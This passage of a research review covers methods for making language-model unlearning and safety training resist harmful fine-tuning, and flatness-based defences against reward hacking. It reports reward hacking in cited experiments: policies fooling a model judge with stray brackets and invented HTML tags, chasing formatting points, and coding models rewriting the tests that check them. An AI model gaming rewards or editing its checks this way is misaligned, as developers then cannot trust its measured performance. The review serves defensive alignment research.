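SAM itself reduces general ability only slightly. Adding it to NPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 44% to 42%. NPO caused most of the loss, since the original model scores about 60%. RMU, a gentler unlearning method that scrambles the model's activations on the material to be forgotten, kept MMLU at 57%, but adding SAM hardly helped it withstand fine-tuning. After one pass of fine-tuning on 20 texts, accuracy on the hazardous questions was 61% with RMU alone and 58% with SAM added.

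Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU updating only three of the model's 32 layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Extending SAM's perturbation from those three layers to the first seven made the model somewhat more resistant, which supports their explanation.

SAM helped less with copyrighted text. A model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books stopped reproducing passages from them. After relearning, its score for verbatim recall rose to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with 99.6 before unlearning. On news articles, the scores after relearning were 56.6 and 51.5, compared with 58.3 before unlearning, so relearning undid most of the unlearning with or without SAM.

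SAM also helped when the later data was unrelated to the forgotten material. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on news headlines, mathematics problems or film reviews, and the SAM version kept more of its unlearning in each case. Watts and colleagues found that using SAM in pretraining similarly helped models keep ordinary abilities after later fine-tuning.

### Would a larger ball help?

If fine-tuning leaves the ball so quickly, one remedy is to enlarge it. On the Harry Potter task, Fan and colleagues raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1. The model still forgot the books completely, although they write that so large a perturbation prevents effective forgetting. Its verbatim recall after relearning was the lowest of all, at 53.0. The larger radius instead harmed the knowledge the model should have kept, lowering its score from 35.5 to 23.9.

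An older experiment had a much worse outcome. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits while a multi-step attack changed each weight by up to 0.01. They then attacked the weights of the trained networks.

| Largest change per weight | Ordinary training | Training on weight attacks | Tsai and colleagues' loss |
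|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 10% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 10% | 39.8% |

The network trained on weight attacks scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits, even against weight changes a tenth as large as those it had trained on. An ordinary network mostly withstood changes of that size. The most likely explanation is that the network trained on weight attacks never learned to recognize digits. If so, this radius was too large for this training procedure, and we can't tell from the experiment whether training on weight attacks can work.

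SAM and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) are evidence that training with weight perturbations can work at smaller radii. The digit network has about 111,000 weights, so moving each by 0.01 gives a perturbation of length 3.3, about 67 times SAM's usual radius of 0.05 for image networks. The networks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large enough to explain why SAM trains well and the digit network's procedure does not.

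Tsai and colleagues avoided the attack by calculating a limit on the damage. Consider the last layer, which receives activations $z$. If each weight moves by at most $\epsilon$, each class score changes by at most $\epsilon \|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the activations' sizes. The difference between two class scores therefore changes by at most $2\epsilon\|z\|_1$. Changes in earlier layers can grow as they pass through the rest of the network, so the limit for those layers also includes the sizes of the later weights. The training loss has three parts:

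$$\text{classification loss} \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{largest possible change in the margin}) \;+\; \mu \cdot (\text{size of the weights})$$

This needs no inner search and lengthened an epoch from 5.1 to 6.7 seconds. It protected the digit network. On CIFAR-10, one setting raised a small convolutional network's accuracy under weight changes of 0.001 from 13% to 39%, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 59% to 43%. The limit also grows quickly with depth, so it would be very loose for a language model with dozens of layers.

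### Perturbing activations instead

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also makes unlearning more durable, even though its attack doesn't change the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted LAT to two unlearning methods, RMU and gradient ascent (which trains the model to predict the forgotten text badly). In targeted LAT, the adversary tries to make the model reproduce the forgotten text. They fine-tuned each unlearned Zephyr-7B model for up to 20 steps on a single batch of two texts and recorded its highest score during fine-tuning.

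| Method and subject | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, biology | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4% | 31.0% |

The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity. Across all the tests, relearning closed 75% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 60% when it was.

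Part of that difference comes from the models' starting scores. In cybersecurity, the RMU model regained 6.6 points with or without LAT. In biology, the gradient-ascent model regained more with LAT (28.5 points) than without it (25.6). These LAT models ended lower because they had forgotten more before fine-tuning, not because they relearned more slowly. The lower final scores are still useful to a developer, but slower relearning would be stronger evidence that LAT removes the underlying knowledge.

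RMU is the only unlearning method that both research groups tested. After relearning, its biology score was 7 points lower with LAT (43.0% rather than 50.3%). With SAM, it was 3 points lower after one pass over 20 texts. The relearning attacks differed, so these results do not establish that LAT is better, but they suggest that perturbing weights is not automatically better than perturbing activations. LAT also lowered RMU's general scores by 1 to 2 points.

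Vaccine (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) applies a similar idea to refusals. Its premise is that harmful fine-tuning works by shifting the activations that harmful prompts produce. During safety training, Vaccine therefore perturbs those activations to raise the loss on the refusal, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The objective has the same form as that of untargeted LAT. A later version, Targeted Vaccine, perturbs only selected layers.

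### Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

Another way to reach beyond a small ball is to let the adversary fine-tune the model during training. Write $A(\theta)$ for the weights that result when an attacker fine-tunes a model starting from $\theta$. The developer wants

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{A} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}\big(A(\theta)\big) \quad \text{while keeping} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}(\theta) \text{ low}$$

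Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the attacked model tends to give harmful answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. The possible attacks now include long fine-tuning runs that end far from $\theta$.

TAR, a tamper-resistant training method from Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), approximates this with an inner loop of simulated fine-tuning. An exact update would require differentiating through every step of that loop. An approximation that uses less compute takes the gradient at the fine-tuned weights and applies it to the original ones. SAM makes the same approximation when it drops the Hessian term, so a SAM update resembles this procedure with one simulated step.

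Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, object that such inner loops are expensive and that the approximate gradients are biased. They replace the loop with a second, smaller neural network that produces the attack directly:

1. Run a harmful prompt through the model and record the activations at the layers to be attacked.
2. Feed these activations to the attacking network, which outputs a weight change for each layer. Each change is the product of two thin matrices, so its rank is low.
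3. Add the changes to the model, and train the attacking network to make the altered model prefer the harmful answer.
4. After some steps, freeze the attacking network and train the model to prefer the safe answer despite the changes.
5. Remove the changes, and train the model on ordinary tasks while penalizing differences from the original model's predictions.

The model and the attacking network take turns, so the attack adapts as the defence improves. Because step 5 is kept separate, the gradient for ordinary tasks comes from an unaltered model. Low-rank changes save much memory. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 change has about 131,000 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted one. Many people also fine-tune with low-rank changes, so the simulated attack resembles a common real one.

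AntiDote's adversary can produce a different weight change for each prompt, whereas a real attacker who fine-tunes a model has to use one change for all prompts. This gives AntiDote's adversary some of the freedom of an activation adversary, although the same change still applies to every token in a prompt.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on data that was one fifth harmful, then measured the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on ordinary tasks. Booster, another defence from 2024, uses the local gradient of the harmful loss to look for weights that resist harmful fine-tuning. The results below are Sanyal and colleagues' figures averaged over the ten models.

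| Defence | What it disturbs in training | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 38.6% | 91.6% |
| RMU | Activations on harmful text, without an adversary | 33.8% | 89.1% |
| Vaccine | Activations | 32.2% | 92.2% |
| TAR | Weights, by simulated fine-tuning | 29.0% | 91.6% |
| Booster | Weights, along the local harmful gradient | 9.6% | 92.3% |
| AntiDote | Weights, by generated low-rank changes | 7.4% | 92.7% |

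The three weight-based defences take the top three places, but TAR is much closer to Vaccine than to Booster. TAR simulates a longer attack, but this helped less than one would expect, since Booster uses only local information. How a method uses the weight perturbation evidently matters more than whether it perturbs weights.

AntiDote's lead over Booster is also less consistent than Sanyal and colleagues suggest when they describe AntiDote as having the lowest harmfulness throughout. Booster's harmfulness was slightly lower on Aya-8B (9.6% against 9.8%). In a separate comparison by task, Booster's harmfulness after fine-tuning on mathematics problems was 6.5% and AntiDote's was 8.8%. AntiDote's average accuracy on four benchmarks of general ability was 66.4%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with 12 billion weights, AntiDote needed 74 gigabytes of memory and Booster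 needed 83.

The AntiDote conference paper gives the data mixture but not the number of fine-tuning steps. It is therefore unclear whether AntiDote would withstand long fine-tuning by an attacker or only a short run, although the paper's threat model sets no limit on the attacker's budget.

### What happens under stronger attacks

Wang and colleagues tested several of the other defences by fine-tuning defended versions of Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, varying the learning rate by a factor of ten. At the lowest rate, every defence, including Vaccine, TAR and Booster, gave some protection. From four times that rate upwards, most of the defended models became much more harmful but kept almost all of their general ability.

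"Self-Destructive Language Model" argues that earlier defences slow harmful fine-tuning but don't prevent it, because the gradient of harmful data still points towards harmful behaviour. The paper's method, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. If $g_a$ is the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary data, SEAM adds their cosine similarity to the training loss, which pushes them in opposite directions. A harmful fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on ordinary data by about $-\eta\, g_a^\top g_b$, which is positive when the gradients are opposed, so the model gets worse on ordinary data. Two further terms train the model away from harmful answers and towards refusals.

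In one test, SEAM was trained on half of the harm categories in a dataset and attacked with the other half. Ability is the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, ability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 2.5 times the lowest | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
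| 5 times | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 10 times | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Under the strongest attacks, the model produces gibberish, so its harmfulness score of zero doesn't show that it is safe. The weakest attack, which used the lowest learning rate, was the most successful. It compromised SEAM here by Wang and colleagues' standard, which requires harmfulness above 10 while ability stays above 30.

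An attacker could try to avoid the trap by mixing in ordinary data, whose gradient repairs the damage. When one fifth of the data was harmful, SEAM's harmfulness rose only to 9.5 and its ability stayed at 50.8, so this simple attack failed. Wang and colleagues say that attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving ability remain an open problem.

SEAM lowers average ability by less than a point before any attack, and lowers scores on mathematics problems by 1.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning. In the SEAM paper's measurements, training took slightly longer than with TAR and about twice as long as with Vaccine. SEAM also has a different purpose from the other methods. A company that offers fine-tuning to customers wants the model to remain safe and useful, and a customer whose data accidentally contains some harmful text would not want a model that destroys itself.

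### Flattening only the weights that matter for safety

If safety depends on a small part of the network, protecting only that part might cost less. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, propose this for preference training, where a model learns to prefer the safer of two answers. Their method, ShaPO, restricts SAM's perturbation to a set of weights $S$:

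$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\|v_S\| \le \rho} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + v_S)$$

To choose $S$, they train a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe answers using last-layer activations. They then rank neurons by how closely each one's contribution to the activations lines up with the classifier's direction, and keep the top 1%. Perturbing fewer than 0.5% of neurons chosen this way accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss.

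They compared several choices of $S$ on Llama-3-8B, with direct preference optimization (DPO) as the base method. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, averaged over two automated judges.

| Weights perturbed | Prompts like those in training | Four other safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 22.8% |
| Random selection | 20.6% | 22.7% |
| All | 19.3% | 21.0% |
| Safety-related selection | 20.6% | 20.2% |

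Perturbing only the safety-related weights gives the best result on unfamiliar benchmarks, but it beats perturbing all the weights by less than a point and does worse on familiar prompts. ShaPO's headline figures are much better, with only 1.4% unsafe answers on the four other benchmarks. Most of that improvement seems to come from a different base method, Dr. DPO, which reaches 2.1% without weight perturbation. The smaller gain is fairly consistent across four models. ShaPO also keeps a higher win rate than the other methods when the researchers flip up to 40% of the training preferences. It lengthened training on Llama-3-8B from 46 to 89 minutes.

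Yang and colleagues did not fine-tune the finished models, so ShaPO's resistance to later fine-tuning is a prediction. They argue that the model stays safe for any weight change shorter than about

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}})}{\lambda_{\max}}}$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable loss and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature within $S$. ShaPO lowered this curvature to 6.2, compared with 9.5 for Dr. DPO. If the two models had the same loss, the safe distance would grow by about 23%. The formula assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic and that the weight change stays within $S$. An attacker's fine-tuning can change all the weights, including the 99% of neurons that ShaPO leaves out, and a 23% larger radius would make little difference to a run that travels many times further.

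## Do flat optima reduce reward hacking?

Training that favours flat optima reduced reward hacking in most of the published experiments, which used small language models and image generators. The evidence is strongest for policies that exploit a narrow quirk of the reward. Flatness gives no protection where the reward is wrong over a wide, flat region.

Reward hacking means raising a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training changes the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. For mathematics, it may come from a rule that checks the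 final answer or from another language model acting as a judge.

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. The reward model learned from that model's answers, so it should be most accurate for similar ones. But the penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose letting the policy move further while steering it towards regions where the proxy is more accurate. If $J(\phi)$ is the average proxy reward at weights $\phi$, their method, gradient regularization, aims for

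$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The trainer computes the gradient $g$ of the loss $-J$, shifts the weights to $\phi + \varepsilon g$, and computes a second gradient $g'$ there. It then updates the original weights with $g + \gamma(g' - g)/\varepsilon$. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also penalizes the gradient norm to first order, and the two methods can nearly coincide. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the update in the published pseudocode reduces to $g'$. That is SAM without the rescaling of the perturbation to a fixed length.

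The second gradient adds little to the run time because most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### From flat weights to an accurate reward

The theoretical argument starts from the claim that the penalty favours flat maxima in weight space. If the gradient is small throughout a neighbourhood, the reward can't change much within it. But the penalty controls the gradient only at the current weights, and it is zero at any exact maximum, sharp or flat. In practice, training on sampled answers keeps the weights moving, and near a sharp maximum even small movements produce large gradients, which the penalty discourages.

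The argument next needs flat maxima to imply robustness to changes in the policy's actions. Here Ackermann and colleagues build on Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who studied simulated robots. Such a policy computes an average action, such as a set of joint forces, and adds Gaussian noise to it. If $A$ is the Jacobian of the average action with respect to the weights, a small weight change $v$ shifts the action by about $Av$. A reward that stays constant under every weight change up to length $\rho$ therefore also stays constant under the action shifts that those changes produce. Lee and Yoon write the largest shift the policy can withstand as

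$$\Delta \;\le\; \|A\|\,\rho + O(\rho^2)$$

The formula gives an upper limit on $\Delta$, but a guarantee of robustness needs a lower one. Suppose $\rho = 0.1$, and $A$ multiplies one weight by 10 to give the first coordinate of the action and another weight by 0.1 to give the second. The upper limit is then 1, but the permitted weight changes can move the second coordinate by only 0.01, so flatness implies nothing about larger shifts in that coordinate. For a single situation, the guaranteed radius is roughly $\rho$ times the smallest factor, here $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Ackermann and colleagues assume that $A$ has full row rank, which keeps this factor above zero. The guarantee is weaker still across many situations, because the same weight change applies to all of them and can't produce every pattern of shifts.

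Lee and Yoon's experiments support the link better than their formula does. They trained robots with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without SAM, and then added random noise to the actions. The table gives average rewards over five training runs.

| Simulated robot | PPO, no noise | PPO, noise | PPO with SAM, no noise | PPO with SAM, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
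| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

SAM raised rewards even without noise, so part of its lead under noise comes from better policies overall. It also kept a larger share of the reward when noise was added, with 76% on HalfCheetah compared with 31% without SAM. On the same task, SAM reduced the largest curvature from 15,193 to 276. In another test, Lee and Yoon added random noise to the rewards during training, and SAM again lost less. Reward hacking is a much harder problem, because a hackable reward is wrong in the same direction every time, so its errors don't average out as random noise does.

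The last part of the argument assumes that the true reward varies smoothly, changing by at most $L$ times the distance between two actions. If the proxy gives very different scores to two similar actions, at least one of the scores must then be wrong. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that two actions sampled from the policy are within distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than $K$. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, for $K > L\delta$,

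$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(S)$$

The excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward between two answers into the probability that one is preferred. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.1$ and a tenth of all pairs in $S$, the excess loss is at least 0.025. For comparison, random guessing between two answers gives a total loss of 0.69.

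Flatness enters through a limit on $P(S)$. Suppose the reward falls by at most $\hat{L}$ when the action shifts by up to $D$, and the slope of the proxy changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If $Z$ is the policy's noise,

$$P(S) \le 2\,P\big(\|Z\| > r\big), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\Big), \qquad G = \frac{\hat{L}}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

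as long as $K/\delta$ is greater than $G$. Take $\beta = 1$, $D = 0.1$, $K/\delta = 1$ and one-dimensional noise with an average size of 0.1. With $\hat{L} = 0.05$, at most about 1% of pairs can be in $S$. With $\hat{L} = 0.01$, a flatter maximum, the limit is a few pairs in a billion.

The result depends on a small $\beta$, because it rules out pairs only when their steepness $K/\delta$ exceeds roughly twice $\beta$ times the typical size of the noise. A proxy with abrupt spikes, the kind this theory is meant to address, has a large $\beta$, so the result excludes only extremely steep pairs.

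Language models don't satisfy the theory's assumptions. They choose discrete tokens, so there is no Gaussian noise in the actions and no obvious distance between two answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example in the model's hidden activations. But "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" are very similar sentences, and only one can be correct. The researchers concede that the true reward in reasoning tasks may not be continuous. The theory therefore motivates the method, but the case for using it on language models rests on experiments.

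### Results with learned reward models

The first experiments used summaries of Reddit posts, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges so that the true reward could be measured throughout training. For Pythia 1B, a small open language model, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's prediction error declined together late in each phase of training.

These runs used reference resets, which replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

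Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit gradient regularization, because the gradient norm keeps falling after the reward levels off. Resets also loosen the KL penalty. In theory, the optimal policy after $k$ rounds is the one that a penalty $k$ times weaker would give. Weakening the penalty directly, from the start or gradually, helped less than resets did, so the looser penalty doesn't fully explain the gains. In an appendix, they also suggest that each reset helps by keeping the policy close to the good region it has just found. The experiment doesn't separate this from an effect of flatness.

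Experiments with the explicit penalty are a more direct test. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the final answers. The table gives win rates against reference answers for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
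| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization performs best at every model size, though its lead over the KL penalty is under 2 points for the two smaller models. It beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three runs of the full 1.5B pipeline, which included training the reward model. Reference resets beat gradient regularization in the run with the most accurate reward model, 42.4% to 40.2%.

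A smaller test on the Reddit task is less favourable to gradient regularization. With Pythia 1B, the best of four penalty strengths scored 58.4%, and a strength about three times smaller scored 48.7%. If these scores are win rates measured as in the earlier summarization comparison, gradient regularization did worse than a well-tuned KL penalty (62.2%) and far worse than resets. Each figure comes from a single run, and the runs may have differed in length.

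### Results with rules and a judge

The largest effects appeared when a language model judged the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used either a rule or a 1.5B Qwen model to judge whether each answer was correct. The model judge received the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

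| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell, and the 1.5B model ended up far less accurate than when it started. In the 0.5B run, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began, which fits the hack being a sharp maximum. With gradient regularization, training with the 1.5B judge reached the same accuracy as unpenalized training with a 4B judge, in slightly less time (84 minutes against 88).

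The rule-based reward had a different weakness. It gave up to 3 points for correct formatting, summed over separate terms, but only up to 2 for a correct answer. The 0.5B model trained without the penalty concentrated on formatting, while the regularized one formatted its answers slightly worse but solved more problems.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less secure on the mathematics tasks than on AlpacaFarm, because Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks and reused conservative values from the earlier experiments. They did try two learning rates for gradient regularization. A better-chosen KL penalty might close some of the gap, especially for the 0.5B model under the rule, where the KL penalty did worse than no penalty.

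On MATH, a harder collection, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8% without a penalty and to 57.6% with gradient regularization. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the focus on easy questions a form of reward hacking, which stretches the term because the policy does solve those questions.

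Kim, Lee and Yoon (*Flat-RLVR*, 2026) address a related problem, the loss of diversity. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few correct solutions and suppress rarer ones. They apply SAM every few steps and report a higher chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, with no loss of single-attempt accuracy.

### Flat and wrong

The inequality for the excess loss gives only a minimum error, so reducing the number of sharp pairs removes one source of error and leaves the rest. For example, a reward model might add a tenth of a point for every extra sentence. Similar answers would get similar scores, so there may be no sharp pairs, but a policy trained on this reward will become long-winded.

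Ackermann and colleagues concede that their method might favour flat but incorrect maxima and could even cause reward hacking, in which case a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They saw no such case and knew of no proxy with such maxima. A proxy that rewards long answers is a plausible candidate, since *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists length among the known artifacts that existing defences target.

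The best evidence that reward hacking can occur in a flat region comes from a toy environment. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts with a policy that follows a track clockwise, as intended, and collects proxy reward from arrow tiles. It then moves the weights step by step in directions where an estimate of the reward has no curvature. Across ten random seeds, the three policies whose behaviour changed most ended up stepping on and off a single tile, earning a similar proxy reward with no net progress around the track.

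A flat path can therefore connect an honest policy to a hacking one, and penalizing sharpness along that path would not favor the honest policy. The hacking policy might still be sharper in other directions, in which case a sharpness penalty could help. Measuring the full curvature at both policies, ideally in a language model, would be more informative than measuring sharpness along the path.

*Flat-RLVR* illustrates the same problem in theory. Its analysis counts an answer as correct if the verifier accepts it, even if the answer is a hack that fools the verifier. It shows when SAM slows the rate at which common correct answers crowd out rare ones. SAM could therefore preserve a rare hack that ordinary training would have crowded out, or preserve genuine solutions if the hack is already the common answer.

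Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to misbehave on unrelated tasks, is another possible case of a stable unintended behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect to be highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The models' apparent, almost immediate recovery after a few good examples was largely an artifact of response length. When this was corrected for, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. These results concern sensitivity to data, not to weight changes, so they don't establish whether the misaligned solutions are flat.

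### Random weights, images and activations

Random weight noise may also discourage reward hacking. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models without gradients. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the weights about 30 times, measures the reward each time, and moves the weights towards the noise that gave higher rewards. This maximizes the average reward over nearby weights, so it favours flatness in the average direction. They report less reward hacking than with standard reinforcement learning. In one test, the reward depended only on brevity, and reinforcement learning produced replies too short to answer the question.

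In *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that the result would generalize. The commenter argued that whether a strategy counts as a hack depends on what the developer wanted, which the reward function doesn't record, so there is little reason to expect all hacks to be brittle. This seems right as a general point. The brackets that fooled Ackermann and colleagues' judge may have been brittle because they exploited quirks of one small model.

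Image generators allow a combination of methods, because the trainer can differentiate the reward with respect to the image. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, perturb the generator's weights and the finished image, both in the direction that lowers the reward, and then train the generator to score well anyway:

$$\max_\theta \; r\big(x(\theta + v) + \delta\big)$$

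Here $x$ is the generated image, $r$ is the reward model, and $v$ and $\delta$ are the two perturbations. During one ordinary training run, the reward's sharpness around the images correlated at −0.80 with the score from a second reward model and at −0.67 with the score from a third. These two models were not used in training and served as stand-ins for human preference.

Ordinary fine-tuning with one training method, AlignProp, raised the training reward from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered the second model's score from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of hacking. Adding both perturbations raised the scores to 32.0 and 21.53. Gains over stronger training methods were much smaller. In each comparison, seventeen human evaluators chose images from the perturbed training roughly 57% to 68% of the time, but Kim and Sim describe this study as too small to be conclusive. Three reward models may also share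 mistakes, so their agreement doesn't rule out a region where all three are flat and wrong.

Improving the proxy deals with flat errors more directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that expose a reward model's mistakes, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The search doesn't depend on the mistakes being sharp. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion weights against reward models made more robust by broadly similar training. The policies tended to stay closer to the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

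No published work appears to use latent adversarial training (LAT) against reward hacking. Kim and Sim's image perturbations act on the generator's output, not on its hidden layers. The nearest work on activations is *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies coding models that can rewrite the tests that check their programs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to solving the problems, and later learned to rewrite the tests successfully. The paper's remedy uses the model's internal representations to change the training signal, without training the model against an adversary that perturbs its activations. This suppressed the hacking more robustly than steering activations only during generation.
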